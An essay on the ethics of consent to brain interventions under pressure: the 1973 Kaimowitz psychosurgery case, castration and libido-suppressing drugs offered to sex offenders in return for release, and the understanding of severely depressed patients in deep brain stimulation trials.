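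Two three-member committees approved the plan. One reviewed the science, and the other reviewed Doe's consent. The consent committee consisted of a Catholic monsignor, an accountant, and Slovenko, who taught law and psychiatry. Vernon Mark, a neurosurgeon and leading advocate of psychosurgery, had already objected to Rodin. In an August 1972 memo, Rodin recorded Mark's view that Rodin's team had no ethical right to perform this operation on patients without epilepsy.

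Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal services lawyer, found out about the experiment in early January 1973, days before surgeons were due to insert the wires. He told the Detroit Free Press and sued. According to Slovenko, he did so without consulting Doe. Soon afterwards, 13 of the other 23 men under consideration wrote to Kaimowitz that they preferred not to be asked. On 12 March, the first day of the trial, the director of the state's Department of Mental Health withdrew approval for the experiment because of bad publicity. The judges continued the case because the department could have revived the experiment. On 23 March they held that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and they ordered his release after a psychiatrist testified that he could live safely in the community.

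Doe's wishes about the surgery changed during these months. In January he told Slovenko that he would seek it even if he were free, provided tests showed that it would help. He did not think it would secure his release, but he called it "a step in obtaining my release". The opinion dates his change of mind to his return to the community. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Brain on Trial*, however, he told the court about it on 27 March, while he was still in an institution but after the judges had ruled against his detention.

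Slovenko records two reasons for Doe's withdrawal of consent. Doe said he had agreed in order to seem cooperative and improve his chances of release. He had also since read articles and a book about psychosurgery and understood the risks better. The judges contrasted his withdrawal with his answers in January to show how detention had affected his consent. They may have been right, but by the time he withdrew, Doe had both a prospect of freedom and new information, and we cannot tell from his case alone which changed his mind.

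### What the judges held

The judges took their account of valid consent from the Nuremberg Code, ten principles for human experiments that an American tribunal set out after the Second World War. The Code requires consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary, requirements that correspond closely to capacity, understanding and voluntariness.

The judges accepted that Doe was intelligent enough to follow an explanation. But staff had made nearly all his decisions for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. The judges concluded that this way of life weakens a patient's capacity to decide about irreversible brain surgery. They also held that doctors knew too little about the operation for anyone to give knowledgeable consent.

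In considering whether consent was voluntary, the judges pointed to how much the hospital controlled. Permission to keep a lamp in his room or picnic on the grounds with his family had become a major matter for Doe. The judges reasoned that a patient who thinks his release may depend on pleasing the staff cannot deal with them as an equal, even if the staff put no direct pressure on him. They also ruled that parents or guardians could not consent on a patient's behalf to something he could not consent to himself.

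The judges added two constitutional grounds. The First Amendment protects the expression of ideas, so in their view it must also protect the ability to generate ideas, which this surgery could damage. They also extended the right of privacy to the mind, arguing that a person's thoughts deserve at least as much protection as the marital bed. The state could override these rights only for a compelling reason, and it had not shown one.

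The ban was narrower than some of the court's language suggests. It covered experimental psychosurgery on adults detained in Michigan's mental health system. It left three things open:

- Detained patients could still consent to accepted brain operations, such as the removal of a tumour.
- They might one day be able to consent to the proposed surgery itself, if it became an accepted procedure and suitable review was in place.
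- The judges did not decide whether patients who were not detained could consent to the experiment.

The judges also did not need to decide whether Michigan could lawfully run such an experiment with valid consent, because they had found that Doe could not consent. Burt and Allen (1973), Doe's court-appointed lawyers, argued in their brief, *Experimental Neurosurgery*, that state-compelled psychosurgery would be cruel and unusual punishment, but the judges left that question open too.

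### Damaged capacity or the hope of release?

A comment in the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, argues that the judges confused capacity with voluntariness. They had no evidence that Doe was unable to understand the experiment, and the doctors' criteria required candidates to understand it fully. If detention affected his decision, it did so by giving him a reason to please the staff, which is a problem of voluntariness.

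The 13 letters support this objection. The defendants cited them to show that detained patients could make up their own minds. The judges dismissed the letters too quickly, calling them irrelevant partly because nobody had shown that the doctors ever asked these men to take part. The men lived under the same kind of institutional control as Doe, yet they formed a view and expressed it against the authorities' plans, so detention had evidently not destroyed their capacity to choose. But the letters do not show that Doe agreed freely. A refusal that goes against what the staff want is good evidence of a patient's own will, while an agreement that might help him get out is weaker evidence. The men also had an outside lawyer to write to, which Doe did not have when he signed.

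The hope of release is therefore the better argument, and the ruling on Doe's detention strengthens it. On a moralised baseline, Michigan would already have freed him, so Doe was offering part of his brain in the hope of getting something the state owed him. Wertheimer's test does not quite cover this, because nobody proposed to keep him locked up if he refused. Still, the same department ran the experiment and the hospital, and its director testified that detained patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear. A department that knows this should not only avoid threats but also decide separately whether to release the patient, and make sure he knows it has done so, before anyone mentions surgery.

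This argument does not apply to every patient the ruling covers. Some patients are lawfully detained and would stay detained whatever they decided about surgery. Their hope of release might be mistaken, which is a problem of understanding. Or staff might be encouraging that hope, which raises the same issues as offering offenders shorter sentences. Neither possibility shows that all detained patients are incapable of valid consent.

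The judges' argument about knowledge is too broad. As the N.Y.U. comment points out, if doctors knew too little for Doe to consent, they knew too little for anyone to. The comment finds an answer in the briefs of Doe's lawyers and of the American Orthopsychiatric Association, which took part in the case. Both argued that doctors should not perform the experiment on detained patients, because it was "at the far end of legally permissible experiments" and detained patients were the people whose voluntariness was most in doubt.

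That is a good reason for caution, but people can knowingly accept an uncertain risk if someone tells them how uncertain it is. A more specific fault was that Doe's consent form did not mention blunted emotions, apathy or memory damage, all of which the judges found psychosurgery could cause. Slovenko thought Doe knew the possible side effects, including death, but the form left out the ones he most needed to know about when deciding whether to let surgeons alter his emotions.

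### Would the reasoning stop ordinary treatment?

If detention destroyed the capacity to consent to brain surgery, it would do so whether or not the surgery was experimental. The judges avoided this result by making the consent requirement stricter as a procedure becomes more dangerous, more intrusive and less certain to help. The N.Y.U. comment accepts the stricter scrutiny but doubts the line between accepted and experimental surgery, because doctors disagree about what they accept and every accepted operation was once new. The comment proposes asking instead whether the evidence makes a procedure reasonable, a test that Doe's operation would also have failed.

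The constitutional argument is harder to limit to psychosurgery. *The Devil's Advocate*, a 1974 column in a psychiatry and law journal, objects that medication and psychotherapy also interfere with the freedom to generate ideas, and that education may interfere most. It also argues that the ordinary law of assault and informed consent protected Doe well enough. The N.Y.U. comment replies that psychotherapy and education change people gradually, do not physically enter the brain, and leave people able to resist. This is a fair answer for psychotherapy and education, but a weaker one for medication, which acts directly on the brain and is hard to resist once swallowed.

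It is also odd to use a patient's freedom of thought to stop him from making a choice. The National Commission that later wrote the Belmont Report discussed this problem in *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research*, published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1977. The study cites critics who argued that the Constitution protects a competent person's right to decide whether to allow interference with his mind, so it can no more forbid consent to psychosurgery than consent to psychotherapy. The N.Y.U. comment tries to defend the ruling by interpreting it to mean that surgery violates these rights only without valid consent. That reading is more plausible, but it makes the constitutional grounds nearly redundant, because surgery without valid consent is already unlawful.

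### Protecting patients by refusing their consent

These criticisms amount to a charge of paternalism, since the court protected detained patients by declaring that their agreement could not count. M. Hunter Brown, a surgeon in California, told the National Commission that disputes over consent were depriving such patients of possible benefits, and suggested that a neutral ombudsman could solve the problem. The N.Y.U. comment describes a patient, Arthur P., whose violent episodes had continued through more than six years of psychiatric treatment and drugs. Staff were trying to commit him to isolation for life, and a ban on an effective operation could keep someone like him there.

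Doe's lawyers replied that the state's power over a detained patient inevitably taints any apparent consent to psychosurgery. Burt also told a newspaper that Doe should have either long-term psychotherapy or his freedom, and that even after release he could not choose freely while he faced the threat of another commitment. On this view, the ruling limits the state more than the patient, because it stops Michigan from detaining a man, controlling his only way out and then relying on his consent to an experiment on his brain.

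The reply works for Doe, because the state could remove the pressure by releasing him, and once it seemed likely to do so he no longer wanted the operation. It is weaker for Arthur P., assuming he really was too dangerous to release and surgeons had good evidence that an operation would help, because refusing his consent would not give him a freer choice later. But nobody had such evidence about the operation planned for Doe. According to the American Orthopsychiatric Association's brief, doctors had never used the recording wires on anyone without a major neurological disorder. The judges could have stopped this experiment for lack of evidence without deciding what detained people can consent to.

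### Review instead of a ban

Other states tried to check consent case by case. In 1973 Oregon began to require that a nine-member board approve each psychosurgical operation after reviewing the patient's consent and the medical reasons for it. California passed two laws in 1974. One required a court's permission for psychosurgery on detained offenders. The other required patients in mental institutions to have capacity and consent in writing, and their doctor to have exhausted other appropriate treatments. Three appointed physicians then had to examine the patient and agree unanimously. Surgeons had to wait at least 72 hours after the patient signed.

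In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), two patients and their doctors challenged the second law in the California Court of Appeal. One patient wanted psychosurgery and the other had received electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). The court agreed with the Michigan judges that nobody can adequately confirm that a detained patient's consent to psychosurgery is voluntary, but it held that a review committee could decide for such patients.

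The court also allowed the state to review the operation itself for patients who were competent and not detained, because psychosurgery was experimental and irreversible, and money could not adequately compensate someone it had harmed. It did not allow the state to overrule such a patient's valid consent to ECT, because ECT was an established treatment. The court still struck down the rules because the requirement that treatment be "critically needed" was too vague, compulsory disclosure to a relative invaded the patient's privacy, and patients had no adequate hearing. California replaced the rules with similar ones the same year.

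Under such a law, a committee can investigate whether a patient understands the operation and has chosen it freely, in which case the patient's own consent still authorises the surgery. Alternatively, it can decide for the patient, as *Aden* allowed for those in detention. This may be justified when someone badly needs treatment, but it does not make invalid consent valid. The committee then has to show that the operation is good for the patient, and it should not use his signature to make up for weak medical evidence.

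The National Commission also preferred review to a ban. It had commissioned two studies of 61 patients who had undergone four kinds of psychosurgery. More than half had improved significantly, and the researchers attributed no significant neurological or psychological impairment to the operations. Annas, in *Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, protested that the Commission could reach its conclusion only by counting operations for pain as psychosurgery. Eleven of the patients had sought relief from pain, and most of them did well. But one study covered 27 patients, mostly with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and 14 of them had very favourable results. Neither study tested amygdala surgery as a treatment for aggression, which is a more serious limitation for Doe's case. The findings therefore give little reason to think the Michigan judges had misjudged the operation they were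 considering.

The Commission agreed with those judges that institutions can weaken the ability to choose freely, but thought it unfair to presume this of every detained patient without giving them a chance to prove otherwise. It recommended allowing psychosurgery on prisoners and involuntarily committed patients only under certain conditions. A national board would have to find that the procedure had a demonstrable benefit for the patient's disorder. A review board at a hospital separate from the place of detention would have to approve the operation, and so would a court in which the patient had a lawyer. The patient would have to consent. If the patient was incapable of consenting, a guardian would have to consent and the patient would have to not object. Nobody could use a promise of release or parole to persuade the patient.

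These rules would probably have protected Doe. Rodin, who was running the experiment, had set up both committees that approved Doe's operation. An independent national board would have had no evidence of benefit to rely on, and a lawyer could have challenged his detention before he signed anything. The Commission's definition of psychosurgery also included implanted electrodes and electrical stimulation, so it would cover deep brain stimulation for depression today.

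One commissioner, Patricia King, thought the rules did not go far enough because they required a court's approval for involuntary patients but not for people who had entered an institution voluntarily. King pointed out that the Commission had no data showing that the two groups really differed, and that some "voluntary" patients might have committed themselves as part of a plea bargain.

The government went further for patients in detention. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) left most psychosurgery to voluntary regulation by the medical profession, but announced a ban within federally supported programmes for prisoners, children, involuntarily confined patients and anyone unable to consent. The department might lift the ban once there was better evidence of safety and benefit. The ban would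 have stopped few operations, if any, because nearly all psychosurgery took place in private practice. The department acknowledged that it might be excluding some of the patients who could benefit most.

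## Offenders offered brain interventions in return for release

The National Commission did not want anyone to talk a detained patient into psychosurgery by promising him release. A neurocorrective offer uses the same incentive, giving an offender release or a shorter sentence in return for accepting an intervention on the brain. Pugh and Douglas, in *Neurointerventions as Criminal Rehabilitation*, report that states have usually imposed such interventions as a condition of parole or early release. Some of the offenders are addicted to drugs and take a substitute such as methadone, but most of the philosophical argument is about sex offenders and castration.

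Castration counts as a brain intervention here because its purpose is to weaken sexual desire. Surgical castration permanently removes the testicles, which make most of a man's testosterone. "Chemical castration" uses drugs instead. The BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons* describes two kinds, anti-androgens, which reduce testosterone, and selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a type of antidepressant, which limit invasive sexual thoughts. A man can stop taking the drugs, though he may go back to prison if his parole depends on them.

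### Surgery in Czechia and Germany

Surgeons in Czechia castrated 84 men between 2000 and 2016, according to *‘We Won’t Ban Castrating Pervs Despite What Europe Might Think!’* (Lišková and Bělehradová, 2019). A man must request the operation himself. The UPR Database, which collects documents from United Nations human rights reviews, lists the other legal conditions. He must be at least 21, have committed a sexual offence and be highly likely to commit another. He must also have a paraphilic disorder, such as a persistent sexual interest in children, and other treatments must have failed or be medically impossible. An expert committee obtains at least two independent opinions, invites him to a meeting and explains that the effects are permanent.

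These safeguards have not satisfied the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), a Council of Europe expert body that first criticised the Czech practice in 2006. In a report on Germany quoted in TimesLIVE's *Council of Europe urges Germany to abolish castration* (2012), the CPT called surgical castration mutilating, irreversible and medically unnecessary, and said that it could easily amount to degrading treatment. The CPT has also warned that patients or prisoners may "acquiesce rather than consent" because they think surgery is their only way to avoid indefinite confinement (quoted in Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, *The various faces of vulnerability*, 2023). In Global Issues' *CZECH REPUBLIC* (2012), Czech rights groups likewise said that men in secure psychiatric facilities agree because they are desperate to get out.

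The Czech government nevertheless widened eligibility in 2016. CPT (2025) again urged it to end the practice and asked it to start collecting annual figures on the operations. In its reply, the Czech Government (2025) said that doctors treated about 1,200 patients for paraphilia in 2024 and that only two requested castration. The CPT is concerned about detained men, but the figure does not separate them from outpatients, who have no release to gain. The low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that detained men can resist the pressure to agree.

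In 2012 Germany was the only other member of the Council of Europe that offered surgical castration. German officials defended it with figures on reoffending. Of 104 men who had the operation between 1970 and 1980, 3% reoffended, compared with 46% of 53 men who refused it or did not get expert approval. But the two groups may have differed from the start. *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?* cites a warning from the bioethicist John McMillan that men who decline castration may be less determined to control their offending than men who go through with it. A man who hears the German figures could easily think that surgery would cut his own risk fifteenfold, though nobody knows whether it would. The same work reports mixed results for the drugs, with some small controlled studies finding less reoffending and others no significant effect.

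### Drugs in England, and orders in America

England uses only drugs. A service for managing "problematic sexual arousal" has run in its prisons since 2015, according to *Medication in men who have committed sex offences*, and a later pilot in the south-west aims to help men continue the medication after release. In 2025 the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that the drugs would be available in 20 prisons, and the Associated Press reported that she was exploring whether to make them mandatory. Her successor, David Lammy, planned to offer them to about 6,400 offenders on a voluntary basis, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*.

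Progress was slower than those announcements implied. GBC's *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being explored to tackle sexual offences* (2026) reported in August that the pilot was due to expand from 10 prisons to 20 in November. Belinda Winder, who has evaluated the treatment, told The Guardian (*Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration*, 2026) that a wide rollout could begin in December 2028. She estimated that clinicians would consider about 3,750 current prisoners for the treatment, a quarter of those serving sentences for sexual offences. By the time she spoke, ministers were reconsidering whether to pursue mandatory treatment.

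A voluntary treatment becomes a neurocorrective offer if a parole board releases men sooner for taking the drugs, and in practice also if prisoners merely believe that it does. It is not one if refusing it does not affect how long a prisoner serves. The Guardian links the government's enthusiasm to a shortage of prison places. The shortage gives the state its own reason to want men to accept, so it is more important to keep treatment clearly separate from parole decisions.

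Some American states order treatment instead of offering it. Pugh and Douglas note that Florida requires testosterone-lowering treatment as part of the sentence for certain sex offenders if a medical expert finds them suitable, and that Louisiana similarly requires an expert's finding. California law requires judges to impose the treatment in some cases. Because these orders do not rely on the offender's consent, the state has to justify them in some other way. The dispute over whether an offender can consent is about offers of treatment, which do depend on his consent.

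### McMillan against Wertheimer and Miller

The CPT seems to assume that a man who must choose between castration and long detention cannot choose voluntarily. McMillan (2013), in *The kindest cut?*, calls this "far from obviously true". He thinks that reducing the passions behind a man's crimes might help him repair a life that has gone badly wrong. In a longer article of the same title (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2014), he argues that states should not use threats or offers to coerce offenders into castration, but he sees no reason to think that Czechia or Germany does so.

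His claim that an offer could coerce drew the most criticism. McMillan compares the castration offer with two of Feinberg's cases, the millionaire's proposal to the desperate mother and a governor's offer to commute a prisoner's death sentence if he takes part in a medical experiment. According to Pugh and Douglas, McMillan thinks the state coerces an offender if it intends him to accept because it will not release him otherwise.

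Wertheimer and Miller replied in the same journal that offering an offender release in return for castration does not coerce him. If the prison term is just, a man who refuses castration serves the sentence he has made himself liable to, so the state is not threatening his rights. They took no view on whether castration is ethically acceptable, but argued that its defenders don't first have to outweigh a concern about coercion.

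Much of this disagreement, like the one between Feinberg and Wertheimer, is about the word "coercion". Wertheimer and Miller use it to mean a wrong that makes consent invalid, while McMillan follows Feinberg in holding that consent to a coercive offer can be valid. In a reply to his critics, McMillan argued that such an offer may cause "moral harm" even when the consent is valid. Both sides can therefore accept that a justly imprisoned man may validly agree to castration. They still disagree about whether the pressure on him is a reason not to make the offer. McMillan is more convincing on this point, because a man who gives up his testicles because others control his freedom has lost something, even if he would rather have the offer than not.

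The comparison with the millionaire is imperfect, though, because Feinberg thought the mother's consent was valid on the grounds that the millionaire had not made her vulnerable, whereas the state did lock up the offender. Pugh and Douglas suggest revising Feinberg's view so that consent to a coercive offer could remain valid as long as the offerer violated no rights in creating the vulnerability. A justly convicted prisoner's consent could then be valid. The revision would also bring Feinberg's view close to Wertheimer's, since validity would again depend on rights.

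McMillan's appeal to the state's intention faces a familiar counterexample. Ryberg and Petersen point out that a doctor may well intend a patient to accept risky surgery because she will die without it, and nobody thinks the doctor coerces her. They also observe in *Surgical castration, coercion and ethics* that the offender's alternative complicates matters, because Czech law allows "security detention" for as long as the protection of society requires.

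The reason for the detention matters more than the intention behind the offer. Shaw (2014) describes a man whom the state will hold for as long as he is dangerous, when both sides know that castration might make him safe sooner. If it did, the state would have to release him because it would no longer have a reason to hold him. Telling him this is closer to giving him information than to offering him a bargain. A fixed sentence served as punishment is different. Castration does not make the man deserve fewer years, so a state that shortens his sentence in return is rewarding him for having the operation.

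Detention for dangerousness creates a particular risk of coercion because it may never end and the state controls the other routes to release. Suppose a hospital owes a man psychotherapy, fails to provide it and then tells him that only surgery will get him out. That looks coercive on Wertheimer's own test, because the hospital is breaking an obligation and leaving him no reasonable alternative. The Czech rule requires that other treatments have already failed, but this protects patients only if the hospital really tried them.

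### Does the state have standing to ask?

In the view of the philosopher Lene Bomann-Larsen, the offer does not coerce the offender, and he can accept it voluntarily. His consent may still be invalid because the state had no standing to make him that offer. Pugh and Douglas explain that by making it, the state fails to recognise him as a moral equal and violates his basic claim to respect.

Bomann-Larsen's main limit is that the treatment must narrowly target the behaviour that led to the conviction. The state could then offer a man convicted of assault early release for taking a drug that reduces extreme violent impulses, but not for taking one that makes him more obedient or harder working. Surgical castration fits this limit badly even for a sex offender, because it reduces his desire for lawful sex along with the desires that led to his crime.

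Ryberg and Petersen object that she has not explained what the state is in a position to offer, or why an offer beyond her limit shows disrespect. The objection has some force. If a prison doctor notices that a burglar also has a violent temper, offering to treat it doesn't seem disrespectful.

But the doctor in that example asks for nothing in return. The problem seems to be that the burglar's release depends on a change that has nothing to do with why he is in prison. The employer who makes a job depend on brain surgery misuses power in a similar way. So the best version of Bomann-Larsen's idea would limit what the state may make a condition of release, but not what treatment it may provide. The burglar's consent to the bargain would then be invalid, but he could validly accept the same treatment if it were offered without conditions.

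Shaw agrees with Bomann-Larsen and also worries that when the state offers a brain intervention to a group of offenders, the public may conclude that everyone in the group needs it, including those who turn it down.

### Vulnerability and pressure short of coercion

Ligthart and colleagues distinguish prisoners' situational vulnerability, which comes from being in the authorities' power, from pathogenic vulnerability, which includes the effects of mental illness and brain injury. Many prisoners have both. One review they cite found that one or two in ten detainees had a serious or complicated head injury, and another three or four in ten might have a milder one. There is also some evidence that a few months in prison weaken self-control.

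The European Court of Human Rights has given weight to situational vulnerability when assessing consent. In *Juhnke v. Turkey*, the government said that a detained woman had agreed to a gynaecological examination. The court was not satisfied that her consent was free, given the authorities' complete control over her and the way they had persuaded her to stop resisting. In *R.S. v. Hungary*, police had a driver catheterised to test him for alcohol or drugs, and the court doubted that he had any real option to refuse. Ligthart and colleagues report that some legal scholars want a presumption that prisoners cannot voluntarily consent to medical procedures initiated by the authorities.

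That presumption makes sense for cases like these two, in which the authorities wanted the procedure for their own purposes and the detainee did not benefit. It would be too strong for every treatment a prison doctor suggests. A man who asks for libido-suppressing drugs because his own desires frighten him is in a different position from the Hungarian driver. It therefore matters who first raised the subject of castration. The Czech requirement that the patient apply for himself gives much less protection if staff have already hinted that he should.

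A prisoner's vulnerability can also be a reason to offer him treatment. He remains situationally vulnerable until his release, but treatment may reduce his pathogenic vulnerability. Withholding a useful treatment from mentally ill prisoners because they are vulnerable could leave them more vulnerable. It is sensible to treat whatever impairs a prisoner's judgement before asking him about any irreversible intervention.

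Holmen and Dore-Horgan (2025), in *The Neurocorrective Offer and Manipulative Pressure*, describe manipulative pressure, a kind of influence between coercion and persuasion. They suggest that some neurocorrective offers put this pressure on offenders, who may give in because of ordinary human psychology and their situational vulnerability. For example, an official might wait until the day a prisoner loses a parole hearing, talk at length about the prisoner's children and give him until the evening to sign. The official has neither threatened the prisoner nor reasoned with him. Holmen and Dore-Horgan argue that there is a moral case against such pressure even when the consent is still valid, because the pressure can harm some offenders and disrespect their autonomy and rationality. When the decision is permanent, a waiting period and an adviser from outside the prison would remove much of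 the pressure with little downside.

The size of the reward raises a separate worry about undue inducement. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* discusses the view that a reduced sentence is an undue influence unless the intervention also benefits the offender medically, and finds the restriction to medical benefits problematic. It is hard to see why only medical benefits should count, since years of freedom are a real benefit too. Wanting that freedom does not distort a prisoner's judgement unless the hope of release stops him from taking in the risks.

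Direct evidence of how offenders experience these offers is scarce. The Czech rights groups report what detained men want, but they are campaigning against the practice. Holmen and Dore-Horgan reason from general facts about psychology. Winder, Grubin and colleagues (2026) have more direct evidence from the English drug service, drawing on qualitative research and case studies about the concerns of patients and staff. They conclude that more men could benefit, but their paper is mainly about what limits the treatment's reach, and the experience of men who take a drug they can stop is weak evidence of how men feel about surgery. John Doe's change of mind once he expected to go free is unusually informative, but it is only one case. Researchers could learn a great deal by asking men after their release whether they would make the same choice again, and by asking those who refused what they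 lost by refusing.

### Could the state do without consent?

All of this assumes that the state needs the offender's consent. Thomas Douglas challenged that assumption in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*. The state imprisons people without their consent, although prison takes away their freedom of movement and association. Douglas argued that anyone who accepts this has to explain why the right to bodily integrity should be so much harder to override.

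Holmen (2021), in *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent*, compares two people who refuse an injection. Helena's would prevent multiple sclerosis. Andy, who is serving his third sentence for violent assault, refuses one that would make him less aggressive. Helena would be the main victim of her own refusal, whereas Andy's could lead to other people being harmed. Holmen concludes that a great enough danger to others could outweigh the need for consent. He also doubts that every compulsory brain intervention threatens a person's agency more than prison does. A lobotomy would, but a drug that curbs an addict's cravings may give him more control over his life. Shaw has argued that compulsory treatment is degrading because it likens offenders to animals or machines, but Holmen replies that locking people up may also liken them to dangerous animals.

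Ryberg thinks the answer also depends on one's theory of punishment. Retributivists, who hold that offenders should suffer in proportion to their crimes, will object to a treatment that shortens a proportionate sentence. But if courts currently punish too harshly, they have a reason to welcome the treatment.

The comparison with prison is a serious argument for compulsory drugs in extreme cases, but not for surgery. Courts make mistakes about guilt, and experts make mistakes about who will reoffend. When a mistake comes to light, the state can release the man or stop the injections so that he loses no more years, though it cannot give back those he has lost. Surgical castration cannot be reversed, so a man who was wrongly castrated continues to suffer its effects after the mistake is found.

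Dore-Horgan (2022), in *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’*, accepts that the state may sometimes intervene without the offender's consent, but only when it can expect the intervention to benefit him. Her reason is the risk of abuse. She argues that people readily overestimate the danger from groups they fear and despise, such as sex offenders, so it isn't enough to require that the harm to the offender be proportionate to the danger he poses. She notes that some jurisdictions can already impose hormonal treatment on men whom it would not benefit.

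Her rule would be useful even when the offender consents, because his consent is so hard to verify. A libido-suppressing drug could meet the rule for a man tormented by his own urges. Surgery would meet it much less often, because it has to be better for him than a drug he could stop taking. If the drug would protect the public about as well, the state has no good reason to offer him surgery in return for release.

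## Desperate patients in trials of brain stimulation for severe depression

People with severe depression who volunteer for experimental deep brain stimulation (DBS) are also under pressure, but it comes from their illness, not from a state that wants them to agree. On Wertheimer's test, it therefore doesn't invalidate their consent. But depression can impair memory and concentration and take away the wish to live, so it might damage the understanding that consent requires. Interviews with patients are fairly reassuring about their ability to decide, but less so about their beliefs about the trial.

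### Who volunteers

These trials admit only people for whom several other treatments have failed. For *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* (2021), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six patients in Australia, all of whom had tried psychotherapy, electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), magnetic stimulation and every class of antidepressant. They had been diagnosed an average of 18 years earlier, and none had a paid job. One said they would have the operation "in a heartbeat rather than live with the agony of depression". Some caregivers thought that the hope of deep brain stimulation (DBS) was keeping the patient from suicide.

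People in the most immediate danger of suicide usually cannot join these trials. BROADEN, the largest trial of deep brain stimulation (DBS) for any psychiatric disorder when its results came out in 2017, excluded anyone at substantial risk of suicide. TRANSCEND, a trial recruiting at American hospitals in 2026, excludes people at significant acute risk, according to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*.

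Most people who show interest in trials of deep brain stimulation for depression never have surgery. NEJM Journal Watch describes one study that attracted 1,098 adults. Of these, 69% had referred themselves and only 8% were referred by a mental health clinician. Only 17 qualified and were willing to relocate for three months.

Not all severely depressed people want the operation. For *Patients' Beliefs About Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, Lawrence, Kaufmann and colleagues interviewed 24 psychiatric inpatients whose depression had resisted treatment. Most had minimal interest in DBS. They worried about the surgery, the side effects and how new the device was, and they doubted that it would work. Severe depression therefore doesn't always make people accept whatever doctors offer. Interviews with trial participants leave out people who don't want DBS, so they may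 make depressed patients in general seem more hopeful than they are.

### Misunderstanding, optimism and hope

One patient may have a therapeutic misconception and mistake the trial for ordinary care. Another may have unrealistic optimism. She understands that she is joining an experiment but thinks, despite the evidence, that she is almost certain to recover. A third may know that the odds are poor and still hope to recover. Her hope doesn't mean she has misunderstood the trial, and it gives no reason to doubt her consent.

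According to BROADEN's main report, *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017), clinicians could increase the stimulation only in fixed steps and had to stop changing it ten weeks after switching it on. Patients could not change their antidepressants or start psychotherapy during the first six months. Anyone who expected a doctor to keep adjusting the treatment until it helped had misunderstood the trial, which is an example of therapeutic misconception. In the Australian trial, the same expectation would have been partly correct, because the researchers began to adjust the stimulation for each patient after five months of test settings. A questionnaire about therapeutic misconception therefore has to match the rules of the particular trial.

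Optimism is also hard to measure. One of Thomson and colleagues' patients had learned from years of failed treatments to expect nothing, and said that "an expectation and a hope are very different things". Another, Patient 4, said "I expect to recover", but admitted that this might be unrealistic optimism and explained that going through with surgery would be impossible without thinking positively. The interviewers judged that Patient 4 did understand that the treatment was experimental.

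An interviewer who asks only "Do you expect to get better?" may record the patient's determination to recover instead of a belief about the odds. The interviewer would learn more by asking how many out of ten similar patients are likely to improve, and then why the patient expects to do better or worse than those patients.

### What participants understood

In *The ethics of research on deep brain stimulation for depression*, Fisher, Dunn and colleagues (2012) assessed 31 participants in two trials. They measured capacity with a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, and therapeutic misconception with a separate scale. They also asked open-ended questions about risks, benefits and how far the researchers would tailor the procedures to each person.

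The participants did extremely well on the capacity interview, yet therapeutic misconception "remained prevalent". Fisher and colleagues found a possible link between the severity of depression and the misconception score, but it was not statistically significant. In Thomson and colleagues' summary of the study, therapeutic misconception includes underestimating the risks, overestimating the chance of benefit, and misunderstanding the purpose of the research. Combining these errors in one score makes it harder to know what to correct, because a patient who understands the purpose but misjudges the odds needs different information from one who thinks the trial is ordinary care.

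Fisher and colleagues concluded that depressed patients were not unusually prone to therapeutic misconception, because other groups of research participants show similar levels of it. This is a good reason not to single out depressed people, but it is less reassuring about their consent, since a common misunderstanding can still lead someone to have brain surgery they would otherwise refuse.

In *Enrolling in Deep Brain Stimulation Research for Depression*, Christopher, Leykin and colleagues (2012) analysed what 26 people considering two DBS trials said in the same kind of capacity interview. Their reasons included a lack of other treatments, a wish to take the initiative, the hope of improvement and a desire to help others. None gave reasons that suggested impaired capacity or a less than voluntary decision, but an interview designed to measure capacity tests voluntariness only indirectly.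 Helen Mayberg and Paul Holtzheimer, who also helped to run BROADEN, co-authored both 2012 papers, so more results from researchers with no part in developing the treatment would be useful.

People may also describe their decision differently once they have the implant. Thomson and colleagues summarise focus groups and interviews in which 15 people who had received DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder looked back on joining a trial. Some thought their illness had affected how well they took in the information, and one said, "I could have cared less about the risks."

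Thomson and colleagues interviewed their own patients before surgery and about nine months after it. Beforehand, the patients could list the dangers of the operation, such as stroke, infection and death, but they knew less about the effects of the stimulation. One imagined that patients wouldn't notice the device once it had settled in. Afterwards, patients said particular settings had caused anxiety, irritability, manic episodes and urges to harm themselves, though most of these effects passed when clinicians changed the settings. Many were also surprised by how long it took to find a setting that helped.

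Patient 4 had felt "over-informed" before the operation but afterwards couldn't remember whether anyone had explained all the risks, and said, "I wasn't listening." This suggests that an interviewer can miss, before surgery, how little weight a patient is giving to the information. Memories of a depressed period may be unreliable, though, so Patient 4 may have understood the information at the time.

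### BROADEN and the odds

Patients in the 2000s had some reason to be hopeful. According to *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, four of six patients had a sustained benefit in the first pilot study of deep brain stimulation in the subcallosal cingulate, a region involved in sadness, published in 2005. The researchers then treated 14 more patients, and 55% of the whole group had responded at the last follow-up. These studies were open-label, so everyone knew the stimulation was on, and they had no control group.

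The device maker St Jude Medical, now part of Abbott, paid for BROADEN, a controlled trial of the treatment. Surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 patients between 2008 and 2012. The researchers randomly assigned 60 to active stimulation and 30 to sham stimulation, in which staff pretended to program the device but left it off for six months. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was in which group. The designers expected at least 40% of the active group to respond, compared with at most 18.5% of the sham group. They defined a response as a fall of 40% or more in the depression score, averaged over months four to six, with no worsening in general functioning.

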